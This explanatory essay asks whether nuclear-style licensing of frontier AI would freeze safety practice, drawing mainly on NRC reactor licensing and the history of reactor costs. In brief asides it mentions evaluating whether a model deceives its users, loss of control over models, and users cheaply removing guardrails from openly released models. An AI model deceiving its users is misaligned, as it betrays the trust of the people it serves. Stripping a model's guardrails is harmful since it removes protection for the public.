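# Could nuclear-style licensing freeze AI safety practice instead of improving it?

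## How reactors are licensed, and the worry about licensing AI the same way

In the United States, a company needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) before it builds a commercial nuclear power plant, and further permission before it runs one. Since 2023, some politicians, executives and legal scholars have proposed a similar system for the most capable artificial intelligence models, in which a developer would need a federal agency's approval before training or releasing one. Opponents argue that NRC licensing made reactors expensive, kept old designs in place and discouraged work on safer ones. They fear that an AI licence would write today's immature safety methods into law and make them hard to replace.

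The idea of licensing AI like nuclear reactors goes back at least to 2023, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked US senators for an agency that would license powerful AI models. Klyman and Piliero (2024) describe his suggestion in *AI and the A-bomb* as a Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for AI. In June 2026 Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, called for an independent AI safety agency like the NRC. Blake Scholl, founder of the aircraft company Boom Supersonic, replied that the NRC had blocked new nuclear power.

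In a post of 10 September, Khanna (2026) asked for "a federal agency like we have for nuclear power and airplanes", for certification of a model's containment before release, and for criminal penalties for anyone who releases a model without it. This certificate would be a licence, though he did not use the word, because developers could be prosecuted for releasing a model without one. The next day, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a more cautious proposal. *The AI Regulatory Commission* (Sunstein, 2026) proposed a multimember commission that could make rules and issue emergency orders, but left open whether it should license anything. Wilkins (2026) reported in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that a bill before Congress goes further and would require a federal permit for advanced AI work.

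The government can already interrupt a release without a licensing procedure. On 12 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that an export control directive barred foreign nationals from using its two newest models, and it cut off all customers to comply. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, likened the episode to an informal, ad hoc evaluation. So part of the dispute is whether a standing procedure would be better than improvised orders.

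Taken literally, Scholl's reply is out of date, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued its third advanced-reactor construction permit of the year in November 2026, according to its *NRC Issues First Construction Permit in Nearly 60 Years* (2026). The reply has more force as history. *NRC Issues First Commercial Reactor Construction Approval in 10 Years*, also from the NRC, reports that a permit granted in March 2026 for a plant in Wyoming was the agency's first for a commercial reactor in nearly a decade and its first in more than 40 years for a design not cooled by ordinary water. But the length of these gaps does not show what caused them. The NRC's *Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* (2009) counts 126 operating licences over five decades and about 100 further plants whose owners began the process and did not finish it "for various reasons". Some of those reasons may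 have been regulatory, but the count does not show how many.

### The commission and its legal test

Until 1954, nuclear technology in the United States was a military matter. The Atomic Energy Act of that year opened it to business and left the Atomic Energy Commission with two jobs, promoting civilian nuclear power and regulating it. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) describes how badly these jobs conflicted. In 1956 the commission's chairman agreed to attend the groundbreaking for Fermi 1, a sodium-cooled reactor near Detroit, before his staff had finished the review needed to authorise construction. The commission then granted the permit, although its expert committee had found too little information to conclude that the reactor could run safely. Two of the reactor's 103 fuel assemblies later melted, but no radiation escaped.

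Congress ended the arrangement with the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, which assigned promotion to a forerunner of the Department of Energy and safety to the NRC. The NRC started work in 1975. This history is behind the word "independent" in proposals like Khanna's. The separation has never been complete. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional outlook survived in key NRC offices. In the 2024 ADVANCE Act, however, Congress directed the NRC to write into its mission that it would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power, and since January 2025 the agency's mission statement has included "enabling" the technology's safe use.

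To license a reactor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must find "reasonable assurance of adequate protection of public health and safety". The words "reasonable" and "adequate" mean that the test requires neither complete proof nor zero risk. The test contains no number, list of equipment or method of analysis, so its wording would not stop a regulator from accepting better methods as they appear.

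In practice, an applicant works through the detailed regulations underneath. The National Academies noted in *Nuclear Regulation in the United States* (2023) that the NRC tailored these rules to light-water reactors, the type cooled by ordinary water that makes up the US commercial fleet. Many of the older rules are prescriptive, meaning they specify the equipment, method or assumption an applicant must use. Over the decades, the NRC has moved towards performance-based rules, which set the required result and let the licensee choose how to achieve it. If licensing freezes safety practice, it is most likely to do so through these detailed regulations.

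### Two routes to a licence

Part 50 of the NRC's regulations sets out a two-step licensing process. Before granting a construction permit, the agency examines the site closely but asks for only a general description of the reactor. The company finishes the design during construction and applies for the operating licence it needs to load fuel. Engineers working on a new design can therefore learn from building it. Investors bear the risk, because the NRC may require extensive rebuilding of a nearly complete plant at the second step. Every commercial reactor in the US fleet was licensed under Part 50 except two units at Vogtle, in Georgia.

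Those two used Part 52, which the NRC created in 1989. Under it, a company can get a combined licence to build and run a plant. The company must supply about as much detail at the start as Part 50 requires at the end, along with a list of inspections, tests and acceptance criteria. Once the NRC verifies that the finished plant meets the criteria, the company may load fuel.

Part 52 also lets a company get a site approved before choosing a reactor. A reactor vendor can ask the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to certify a complete standard design without tying it to a site, which the agency does by writing the design into its regulations. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process*, a certification lasted 15 years as of 2020, and opponents of a particular plant could not reopen the questions it had settled. In March 2026 the NRC added an optional third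 route, Part 53, meant to suit any reactor technology.

### One application, from filing to permit

The Wyoming plant shows how the first step of Part 50 works. TerraPower, which Bill Gates chairs, wants to build a sodium-cooled reactor at Kemmerer. Before filing, it sent the NRC's staff white papers and technical reports so that both sides could find the hard questions early. It filed its application on 28 March 2024, and the staff accepted it for detailed review on 21 May (King 2025, *Staff's Statement in Support of the Uncontested Hearing*). Acceptance means only that an application contains enough to review. In June the staff announced publicly that people could request a hearing and apply to take part as full parties, but nobody did.

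The central document is the safety analysis report, which describes the plant, analyzes hypothetical accidents and explains what would prevent or limit each one. The staff checked it through audits and requests for information, and also reviewed 13 of TerraPower's technical reports. The company filed a revised version of the safety analysis report in October 2025. Some rules did not fit a sodium-cooled plant, so the staff granted four exemptions, including one on the analysis of emergency core cooling. A separate team studied the environmental effects.

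The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent body of technical experts, then heard from the company and the staff in October and November 2025. In a letter of 16 November, it supported the permit and listed matters that TerraPower must justify further before the plant may run, including its passive cooling and protection against sodium fires.

The Atomic Energy Act required a hearing even though nobody had objected. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's commissioners submitted nine written questions, including whether existing fire standards suited a plant whose coolant reacts with air, water and concrete. They checked whether the staff's findings were "reasonably supported in logic and fact", the standard given in their *Memorandum and Order*, and did not repeat the staff's work. They approved the permit as the last of six items at a meeting.

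The permit lets TerraPower build the plant but does not approve the design. As a condition, the company must report every year on its research into one unsolved problem, the possible reaction of sodium with molten salt in the heat exchangers. TerraPower expects to finish construction by February 2031 and must get an operating licence before it can run the plant. World Nuclear News' *NRC issues construction permit for first Natrium plant* reports that the NRC had planned a 27-month review and finished it in 18 months. The process took about two years from filing to permit.

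For later applicants, the hearing on a contested application will now start once the NRC admits the objection, without waiting for the staff to finish reviewing the application, and most cases should end within about a year (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases*, 2026). The agency has also narrowed the expert committee's reviews to novel designs and significant safety questions (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026).

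The applicant pays for nearly all of this. The NRC recovers more than 90 percent of its budget from the companies it regulates, and the National Academies put its fees for an operating or combined licence at many tens of millions of dollars. The applicant's own tests, analyses and documents cost more, at many hundreds of millions. Congress has told the NRC to charge developers of advanced reactors less, and for fiscal year 2025 the agency set their rate at $148 per staff hour, under half its usual charge. The discount lowers the NRC's fees but not the cost of the applicant's own work.

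### What an AI licence would have to judge

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, so which models count keeps changing. An *evaluation* tests what a model can do, such as whether it can help someone make a nerve agent, or how it tends to behave, such as whether it deceives its users. An *alignment method* is a training or design technique meant to make a model pursue the goals its developers intend. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Nuclear engineers also use the term "safety case", and TerraPower's safety analysis report serves much the same purpose.

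The two kinds of licensing are less alike in the evidence available to them. TerraPower's reactor was unusual, but the company could draw on fire codes that already covered reactors cooled by liquid metal. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed federal framework for AI and concludes that the framework relies on measurements that do not yet exist. Experts have not agreed how to evaluate loss of control over a model, or even its capability in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Under the framework, a government centre would develop the methods later, together with the companies whose models it would measure.

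An agency that had to grant licences now would be choosing among unsettled methods, and those choices might stay in force after the reasons for them had gone. The Kemmerer permit suggests one way to avoid this, since the NRC let construction begin with important questions open and left a second decision for later. An AI agency could do the same with a permit to train a model, but not with a licence to release one openly. A reactor stays where it was built, but Klyman and Piliero point out that very little can stop the spread of an openly released model, and that users can cheaply remove its guardrails.

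### Three meanings of ossification

The worry that licensing ossifies a technology covers three separate effects.

In a *design freeze*, products stop changing. Certified reactor designs are the clearest nuclear example. The NRC may modify one only if it finds that the design broke the rules in force at certification, or that adequate protection of the public requires the change. The National Academies found that certifications and combined licences tend to freeze a design early, so companies need approval for changes they later discover are necessary. At Vogtle, it became clear during construction that the design needed significant modifications, which accounts for part of the project's delay and overspending. The rigidity comes from something applicants wanted, a guarantee that nobody could reopen settled questions.

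In a *method freeze*, the accepted ways of proving safety stop changing. The NRC's early rules rely on deterministic analysis, in which engineers assume particular accidents and show that the plant withstands them. Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) instead estimates how likely each chain of failures is and how much harm it would do. A landmark study supported its use in 1975, but the first power-reactor application based on a fully risk-informed, performance-based approach was TerraPower's, in 2024. PRA was never banned in the meantime, but the NRC added it to the older rules without replacing them. Operators of existing plants generally preferred this because they value stable requirements, which shows that licensees as well as regulators can keep an old method in place.

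A *search slowdown* means that fewer people look for better safety measures. According to Longstreth and colleagues, industry witnesses told a Senate subcommittee in 2016 that high NRC fees hindered nuclear innovation, though these witnesses had an interest in lower fees. A search slowdown is the hardest of the three effects to measure because it consists largely of projects that nobody started.

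Evidence for one of these effects is not evidence for the others. The basic light-water design dates from the early days of nuclear power, and analysts developed PRA while utilities kept running reactors of that type. Kemmerer uses sodium cooling, which is as old as Fermi 1, but the way of arguing for the plant's safety is new to power-reactor licensing. High costs could drive researchers away even if the rules allowed every method and design.

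An AI licence that required fresh approval after each round of training could likewise freeze models while leaving researchers free to invent better evaluations. If it instead required a particular evaluation, that test could stay fixed while the models quickly outgrew it. The Office of Rep. Liccardo, a California Democrat, addresses this second danger in an opinion piece that favours a standard that rises with industry's best practice over a fixed one. Scholl's complaint is about reactors that nobody built. Even if he is right about the cause, showing that a licence would hold back evaluations and alignment methods would take different evidence, about how the NRC came to accept or resist new kinds of safety analysis.

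## How much licensing added to the cost and time of building reactors

Blake Scholl's complaint about reactors that nobody built is largely about cost. American reactors became several times more expensive between the mid-1960s and the late 1970s, while the government wrote many more rules for them. Because costs and rules increased together, researchers still disagree about how much of the added cost the rules caused. Of the three kinds of ossification, cost is mainly relevant to the search slowdown.

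### How waits and costs grew

Utilities waited an average of 13 months for a construction permit in 1966 and 37 months in 1970, according to Longstreth and colleagues. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, was short of reviewers. Its licensing and inspection caseload grew sixfold while its staff grew by half. Some of the early delay was therefore probably a backlog that more staff could have reduced without any change to the rules.

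The time between permit and operating licence also grew. At Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania, Unit 1 got its permit in June 1970 and its operating licence in July 1976, about six years later. Unit 2, on the same site, got its permit in May 1974 and its licence in August 1987. Longstreth and colleagues give the second period as eleven years, but their dates show thirteen. Both periods include construction, so they don't measure how long officials spent on review.

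In *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*, Benson (2022) measured review time on its own, from when each application arrived to when the regulator granted it. He divided the reactors at July 1971, when a court ruled on environmental reviews at the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland. Construction permits granted before the ruling took 14 months on average. Applications under review at the time took 40 months, and later ones took 33. Operating licences took an average of 21 months before the ruling and 46 months if they were under review when the court ruled. But waits for construction permits had started rising in the late 1960s, so the ruling cannot explain the whole increase.

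The Energy Information Administration's *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs* gives matching cost figures for 75 plants on which work started between 1966 and 1977. The figures below are "overnight" costs in 1982 dollars per kilowatt of capacity. An overnight cost is what a plant would cost if a company could build it instantly and pay no interest.

| Construction start | Plants | First cost estimate | Final cost | First time estimate (months) | Actual time (months) |
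|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | 11 | $298 | $623 | 52 | 91 |
| 1968–69 | 26 | $361 | $1,062 | 55 | 107 |
| 1970–71 | 12 | $404 | $1,407 | 59 | 132 |
| 1972–73 | 7 | $594 | $1,891 | 65 | 131 |
| 1974–75 | 14 | $615 | $2,346 | 68 | 132 |
| 1976–77 | 5 | $794 | $2,132 | 74 | 112 |

The improvement in the last row may not be real. The sample leaves out plants due to open after 1986, so it could include only the faster projects from 1976–77.

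The cost per kilowatt, including interest, rose from about $700 for the earliest group to about $3,100 for plants started in 1974–75. Roughly three quarters of that increase paid for more land, labour, materials and equipment. Interest and rising prices during construction made up the rest.

### Rules that reached half-built plants

Part 50's two-step process let utilities start building from an unfinished design, and in the 1970s the requirements kept changing while they built. In November 1970 the regulator's staff began publishing regulatory guides, which advise applicants on how to satisfy the rules. Benson counted 36 new guides on design and construction in 1973 and 30 revisions in 1978. In January 1972 the commission also opened a rulemaking on emergency core cooling systems, which keep a reactor's fuel from overheating in an accident. The hearings lasted about 18 months and produced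 more than 20,000 pages of testimony. The commission then applied the new criteria even to reactors it had already licensed, which was rare for a major requirement.

A requirement imposed late in a project costs more than the equipment it calls for. Engineers redo drawings and analyses, and one crew tears out finished work while others wait. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) quotes a 1988 account of this process from the Energy Department's cost database. The account lists the spread of new rules and codes, designers' hurried reactions to them, rework from constantly changing designs, managers' preoccupation with inspections, and the low worker morale that resulted from all of these.

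Critics call the pattern a regulatory ratchet, because officials add requirements more easily than they remove them. Benson's counts only partly fit that description. Large batches of withdrawals came in 1981, 1991 and 2010, long after the burst of new guides, but the pace of new guides fell after 1979 and stayed fairly low. The guides are also an imperfect measure, because they are not binding and many of the early ones may have explained existing rules.

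### Hearings and the Calvert Cliffs ruling

Opponents of nuclear power also learned to use the licensing process. Longstreth and colleagues count one contested hearing with a major intervention in 1966 and nine in 1970. In July 1971, local opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant won their case in a federal appeals court. The court held that the recently enacted National Environmental Policy Act required the commission to write its own statement of each plant's environmental effects. The commission could no longer rely on reports from the utility or other agencies, and it had to consider effects other than radiation. Licensing stopped for 18 months while the commission rewrote its procedures.

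Evidence on how much the hearings themselves delayed plants comes from Cohen (1979), who studied licensing cases from 1966 onwards. Benson reports that in Cohen's data the regulator rejected or set aside 89 of 103 substantive objections and upheld only four major ones. But among applications from the same year, those that drew objections about accident safety took about 11 months longer. Objections about environmental reviews were associated with about six extra months, though that estimate is less precise. Procedural objections made no measurable difference.

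Cohen concluded that most of the delay came from the staff's uncertainty about whether the reactors were safe, and little from legal manoeuvres. She also found that intervention had a major effect on plant costs, although it was not associated with direct technical changes to the plants. If she was right, a law that only silenced objectors would have saved less time than its supporters hoped, because the staff would still have doubted the reactors' safety.

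State governments opposed reactors more actively at the operating-licence stage, where the average state filed 28 documents per case, compared with about two in a construction permit case. Among reactors whose owners applied in the same year, Benson found that a large increase in state filings (one standard deviation) was associated with a wait about 9 percent longer. Shoreham on Long Island, Seabrook in New Hampshire and the two Diablo Canyon reactors in California drew by far the most filings. Benson rightly does not claim that the filings caused the longer waits, since a project's own problems can both attract objections and delay it.

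### The dose standard

Critics also object to the standard that requires radiation doses to be "as low as reasonably achievable", or ALARA. A plant must keep doses under a fixed legal limit and then reduce them further wherever it reasonably can. A designer can work out how much shielding meets the fixed limit, but how much ALARA requires depends on what the technology allows and on what a reviewer thinks is worth the money. Critics suspect that if the industry saves money elsewhere, the regulator can treat more protection as reasonable because the industry can now afford it.

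The word "reasonably" can also limit spending, because it gives a utility grounds to refuse a measure that costs far more than it is worth. It is hard to know which effect was stronger in practice. Neither the Energy Information Administration nor Eash-Gates and colleagues separated the standard's cost from everything else, and Longstreth and colleagues recommend only that the government assess the standard's value. ALARA may well have added to the cost of reactors, but the argument against it is based on an incentive rather than an estimate of how much it added.

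### What delay costs by itself

Delay raises the price of a plant even if nobody changes a single pipe. Suppose a utility spends an amount C in equal yearly instalments over T years and pays interest at a rate r. Each instalment gathers interest until the plant opens, so the total cost is

C × ((1 + r)^T − 1) / (rT).

At 10 percent interest, the final cost of a six-year project is 1.29 times its cost before interest, and that of a thirteen-year project is 1.89 times. Lengthening construction from Beaver Valley 1's six years to Beaver Valley 2's thirteen would therefore raise the final cost by 47 percent through delay alone.

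That result depends heavily on the interest rate. At 4 percent, the same delay adds only 16 percent. If C is in constant prices, the right rate is the real interest rate, which subtracts inflation, and inflation was high in the 1970s. The rate the Energy Information Administration used for reactor loans was below inflation in five of the years between 1971 and 1981, which helps explain why time-related costs made up only a quarter of the increase in its data. Real interest rates rose after 1981, which raised costs most for plants started in the mid-1970s.

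The cost of a delay also depends on when it comes. Suppose a company has spent a fiftieth of C on engineering by the time it applies for a construction permit. Two extra years of review, the increase between 1966 and 1970, would add less than half a percent of C in interest at the 10 percent rate. If a plant took six years to build and then waited another year for its operating licence, that year would add about 13 percent of C. Slow permits frustrated utilities, but on this arithmetic they added far less to costs than delays that came after most of the money had been spent.

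### What the cost studies could separate

Economists began trying to measure the effect of regulation while the plants were still being built. Mooz (1978), in *Cost analysis of light water reactor power plants*, compared 39 reactors, using the date of the construction permit as a stand-in for the rules in force. After adjusting for size, region, cooling towers and the builder's experience, he found that costs rose by about $140 per kilowatt with each later year. He concluded that the time taken to get a permit and build the plant probably affected cost less than people believed. When he repeated the work with 55 plants, the yearly increase was about the same.

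Charles Komanoff, an energy analyst, studied 46 reactors completed between 1972 and 1978. To explain their costs, he used the total capacity of the American nuclear industry instead of the date, reasoning that a growing industry provokes new standards. In his equation, cost per kilowatt rises 49 percent with each doubling of industry capacity (an exponent of 0.577). Komanoff interpreted this as the reverse of learning, with costs rising as the industry gained experience. Individual engineering firms did cut costs by about 7 percent with each doubling of the number of plants they had designed, but new regulation outweighed that gain.

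Neither man measured regulation directly. Many other things changed as the years passed and the industry grew, including the size of reactors, the supply of skilled workers and the companies' experience. The Energy Information Administration tried a weighted count of regulations and a measure of industry size, but neither predicted costs any better than the construction start date, which it used instead. It found that, other things equal, overnight cost, which excludes interest, rose by about 9 percent with each later year. A project that took 1 percent longer also had a 1.2 percent higher overnight cost.

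Those two estimates are the most useful ones from the period, but the statisticians acknowledged that they could not separate the effect of new rules from that of industry learning in the start-date figure, or the effect of rule changes from that of poor management in the construction-time figure. The same difficulty recurs throughout the dispute, which Benson traces from a 1980 paper by Paik and Schriver to the present. In *Cost savings from nuclear regulatory reform*, Canterbery warns against blaming the regulator for every delay, because managers may be more at fault than the NRC when builders have to tear out and redo bad work.

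More recently, Eash-Gates and colleagues tracked 61 categories of cost for one Westinghouse reactor design between 1976 and 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, made up 72 percent of the increase. The basic reactor stayed the same, so most of the extra money went on planning, checking and managing the work. Rules require much of that activity, but a badly organised project also needs more of it.

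They also looked closely at the containment building, the steel and concrete shell around the reactor. They attributed about 30 percent of its cost increase between 1976 and 2017 to safety inspectors and compliance work slowing down construction. This figure can't be applied to the whole plant, because the direct costs they examined were only 3 or 4 percent of the total in 1976 and 1987. It also excludes design changes that Westinghouse made partly for safety, such as the much thicker steel vessel of its later reactor.

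Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns*, used a different method and got a lower figure. They compared engineering models of two plants entering service in 1987. The better-run plant cost $1.46 billion before interest and took 72 months, while the typical one cost $2.53 billion and took 98. They attributed 22 percent of the excess cost and 13 percent of the delay to the NRC, but largely by assumption, since they held the NRC responsible for all the rework that resulted from incomplete designs.

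The comparison also leaves out the cost of rules that both plants had to meet. It is better evidence about management than about licensing, because a typical project cost 74 percent more than a good one with the same regulator and the same opening year.

### France and South Korea

Other countries also licensed reactors, and not all of them saw costs rise as they did in the United States. In *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) collected overnight costs for 349 reactors in seven countries and concluded that nuclear technology does not inherently become more expensive. Nordhaus argued in the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* that the dramatic increases occurred in the United States after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, when about a third of the US fleet was under construction. A chart in AEI's *Can America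 Build Nuclear Again?* shows costs for those plants reaching nearly $11,000 per kilowatt, in 2010 dollars, while French costs rose more modestly.

Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, objected to nearly every step of that paper's analysis. They argued that overnight costs leave out interest, which is a large part of the cost of a slow project. The French total of €73 billion, taken from a state audit, left out €10 billion of engineering and start-up costs. They put the correct total at €83 billion, or €106 billion with interest. Among the seven countries, only South Korea showed falling costs in the modern period, and its numbers came from the national utility without an independent audit.

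The critics have the stronger argument about whether escalation is inherent, since costs rose almost everywhere, but they don't explain away the differences between countries. The missing €10 billion is about a seventh of the French total, which is small compared with an American increase of several hundred percent, although its effect on the French trend depends on which plants it belongs to. South Korea's construction times are easier to check than its accounts, and Eash-Gates and colleagues note that it has built reactors faster than the global median since 1990, as have China and Japan.

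Several differences could explain this. The Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* blames regulation for American costs, but credits the French and South Korean results to state-owned companies that built standard designs for state-owned utilities. *Global Divergence in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2022) suggests that local governments with real autonomy slow projects down, which fits Benson's evidence on American states. France and South Korea show that a country can license reactors without American costs. But because they differed from the United States in ownership, standardisation and central control all at once, their results don't show which of these advantages kept costs down.

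The evidence is clearest for standardisation. According to Eash-Gates and colleagues, Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel found that it lowered costs in both France and the United States, while design innovation raised them. But Eash-Gates and colleagues found that costs rose within each of the four standard reactor designs built in the largest numbers in the United States. In three of the four, the first plant was the cheapest. Plants with the same reactor model still differed in their other parts and site conditions. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel's result means that builders have a financial reason to repeat an old design whatever the regulator does, so some of the design freeze would probably have happened anyway.

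### Other causes

Utilities had ordered 70 gigawatts of new capacity before the first full-scale commercial plants began operating, according to the Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study* (2017), so nobody yet knew what a large plant really cost. Part of the gap between estimates and final bills therefore reflects early estimates that were too low, rather than burdens added later.

Weak demand explains much of the collapse in reactor orders. Electricity use grew more slowly than utilities had forecast, and the last new order came in 1978, the year before the Three Mile Island accident. Koomey and colleagues note that 40 percent of all American reactor cancellations came before the accident. Poberejsky and Gex (2024), in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, reply that utilities abandoned 32 partly built reactors between 1980 and 1984, compared with three before the accident.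 These counts are compatible because the market for new reactors had failed before 1979, and the accident and the stricter oversight that followed helped end projects already under way.

Poberejsky and Gex go further and estimate that the United States would have had another 200 reactors without the accident. They also find a shortfall of about $3 billion in the value of American nuclear energy patents, which would be the kind of slowdown in innovation that critics fear. Both estimates compare the United States with a weighted mix of other countries. They can therefore include the effects of anything else that hit the United States harder after 1979, such as weak demand, and are best read as upper limits.

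Poor management can help explain why each kilowatt took so much more labour and material, which weak demand alone cannot. In the Energy Information Administration's data, utilities that managed their own construction built plants for about 35 percent less than those that hired outside managers. Komanoff had found the opposite, but his data included only six such plants. The Washington Public Power Supply System tried to build five plants at once, on three sites and with three different reactor designs, and the project ended in one of the largest municipal bond defaults in American history. According to interviews with craft workers cited by Eash-Gates and colleagues, the workers were unproductive for 75 percent of their scheduled hours, mostly because of missing tools and materials, crowded work areas and clashing schedules. Rule changes may have caused some of that disorder, but regulators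 are not normally responsible for missing tools.

Coal plants also became more expensive in the 1970s, according to a research institute for state utility regulators (NRRI 1980). This suggests that some of the causes were not specific to nuclear power. Regulation could still be one of them, because coal plants faced new rules too. GAO's *The Effects of Regulation on the Electric Utility Industry* found that utilities were paying for pollution controls, permits and delays across the industry.

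Lost skills and cheap gas mostly affected the industry after the 1970s. American companies were building dozens of reactors in that decade, so they were still in practice. After a long gap in construction, the crews at Vogtle and at V.C. Summer in South Carolina installed concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly than the industry's guidelines assumed. France and Finland also had long delays on recent projects, which the Cato Institute's *Would a Carbon Tax Rejuvenate Nuclear Energy?* attributes to regulation, design choices and mismanagement. Cheap natural gas has threatened plants in recent decades by lowering the price they must compete with, but it did not make them harder to build. In the 1970s, their main competitor was coal.

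### How much regulation can account for

The Energy Information Administration's estimates allow a rough calculation of regulation's share of cost growth. Overnight cost rose by a factor of 3.8, or nearly two doublings, between plants started in 1966–67 and those started in 1974–75. Cost rose 9 percent with each later year of construction start, which compounds to about one doubling over eight years. If regulation caused all of that increase, the rules in force when construction began account for about half the growth. Construction time also rose from 91 to 132 months. At a 1.2 percent increase in cost for each 1 percent increase in construction time, this raised cost by a further factor of about 1.6. If regulation caused all of the added time too, its share would be around 85 percent.

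A reasonable guess is that regulation as a whole had about a half share in the 1970s, with a wide margin on both sides. The evidence on management makes 85 percent very hard to believe. The share could also be well under half, since other things besides the rules got worse over time, although industry learning may have hidden part of the rules' effect. The licensing procedure itself, meaning applications, reviews and hearings before construction, probably accounts for much less, because it delayed projects when little money was at stake.

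Critics often say that unstable rules did the most damage, and for any single requirement this is probably true. A utility that knows about a rule in advance can design for it, while one that learns of it halfway through has to rebuild. Benson's figures on Calvert Cliffs fit this. Applications caught by the ruling took 40 months, while those filed afterwards, under the same requirement, took 33. The groups of American plants with standardised designs also needed fewer amendments to their safety reports than other plants of their time, but there were too few of these groups to prove much.

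The strictness of the rules at the start of construction may have added more to the total cost than everything that happened during construction, based on the rough calculation above. A promise not to change the rules would have spared utilities a lot of rework, but they would still have had to build to the stricter standards already in force. It would also have kept better requirements out of plants already under construction. The NRC later accepted some of that tradeoff when it created Part 52.

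## Why new reactor designs were slow to win approval

Utilities that ordered light-water reactors at least had rules that suited the design. A company that wants to cool a reactor with liquid sodium, molten salt or gas must satisfy, or find a way around, many requirements that assume water. Critics of the NRC say this mismatch is a main reason the US commercial fleet still consists of light-water reactors. The economist Robin Cowan gave a rival explanation in 1990, that light water had beaten the alternatives before the NRC existed.

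### Rules that assume water

The NRC told Congress in 2012 that the safety philosophy behind its regulations applied to every kind of reactor, but that the specific, prescriptive parts clearly focused on large light-water plants, according to its *Draft Regulatory Analysis for the Proposed Rule* (2024). When a requirement does not fit a design, the applicant can request an exemption, as TerraPower did for emergency core cooling at Kemmerer, or argue that the requirement does not apply. If the NRC refuses, the applicant must produce evidence that may not exist yet.

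Existing light-water plants must have a massive containment building as the last barrier against a release of radiation. Some developers of newer designs want the NRC to relax this requirement, which would save them a lot of money. Their request has a physical basis, since many of these reactors run at close to atmospheric pressure, which would put less force behind an accident, and many hold less radioactive material. But the National Academies point out that developers must still back their safety claims with tests and analysis, and that the new designs have hazards of their own. Sodium coolant has often leaked and burned in past reactors, and molten salt can corrode pipes or freeze inside them. A developer may therefore have to ask the NRC to relax a rule written for water-cooled plants while also supplying extra evidence about hazards those plants never had.

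That proof can take a long time to build. The NRC's *Past Non-Light Water Reactor Activities and Pre-application Safety Evaluation Reports* lists a June 2002 request for information about a proposed pebble-bed reactor's fuel, which contains small coated particles of nuclear material. It also lists a 2004 study of coated-particle fuel and a 2020 report from the Electric Power Research Institute on such fuel's performance. Those 18 years show how far a new fuel starts behind an old one, for which utilities have decades of operating records. They are a poor measure of the NRC's speed, since developers came and went in between.

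The applicant also pays by the hour for the NRC staff's review. Even at the reduced rate for advanced reactors, a question that takes the staff 1,000 hours costs the company $148,000. Unfamiliar designs raise more questions, so the first company to propose a coolant pays for much of the staff's education, and a later company with a similar reactor benefits. This gives every developer some reason to wait for another to go first.

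Longstreth and colleagues recommend that Congress reduce or abolish application fees and fund the NRC from general taxation. That would remove the awkward incentive the fees create, but applicants would still have to pay for their own tests, analyses and documents, which make up most of the expense. A developer must spend much of this money before it knows whether the NRC will approve its design, and the NRC may then reject a feature or add an unexpected, costly requirement. For a small company with one product, that risk is probably a bigger deterrent than the NRC's hourly fees.

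### The case that light water had already won

Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, applied a general theory of competing technologies to the history of nuclear power. If each sale of a technology makes the next unit cheaper, or gives later buyers more reason to trust it, a technology with an early lead attracts more buyers, and their purchases extend the lead. Eventually the whole market may settle on that technology, which economists call lock-in, even if a rival would have turned out better with the same investment.

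Light-water reactors got their lead from the US Navy, which developed them heavily for submarines. By the end of 1960, shipyards had launched 13 nuclear ships and were building 33 more. Westinghouse and General Electric, the two companies that dominated the business, had by then finished or started eight civilian power reactors. They later offered utilities complete plants at fixed prices and bore any unforeseen costs themselves. In 1963, General Electric promised electricity from Oyster Creek, in New Jersey, at 0.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, 60 percent below the cost the Atomic Energy Commission had quoted a year earlier. Government subsidies also helped light-water reactors, because they covered only reactor types already tested in the United States.

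Buyers relied more on promises than on experience. Cowan cites figures from the historians Irwin Bupp and Jean-Claude Derian showing that in 1968 the average reactor on order had a capacity of 926 megawatts, while the largest light-water reactor that had run for at least a year had a capacity of 200 megawatts. Light water's lead still mattered, because utilities saw other utilities ordering only light-water reactors.

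If American licensing made light water reactors dominant, as its critics argue, their lead should have opened up after the rules tightened in the 1970s and been much smaller in countries with their own regulators. If Cowan is right that the cause was lock-in, the lead should have appeared earlier and spread abroad with reactor sales.

The dates fit lock-in much better. Nuclear Engineering International notes that in the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate, and Britain and France spent 15 years trying to make one gas-cooled design the basis of the world's programmes. According to Bupp and Derian, quoted in Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance*, that design was last sold in 1967. By the end of 1975, the year the NRC started work, light water completely dominated the world market, with only Canada's heavy-water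 reactor surviving as possible competition.

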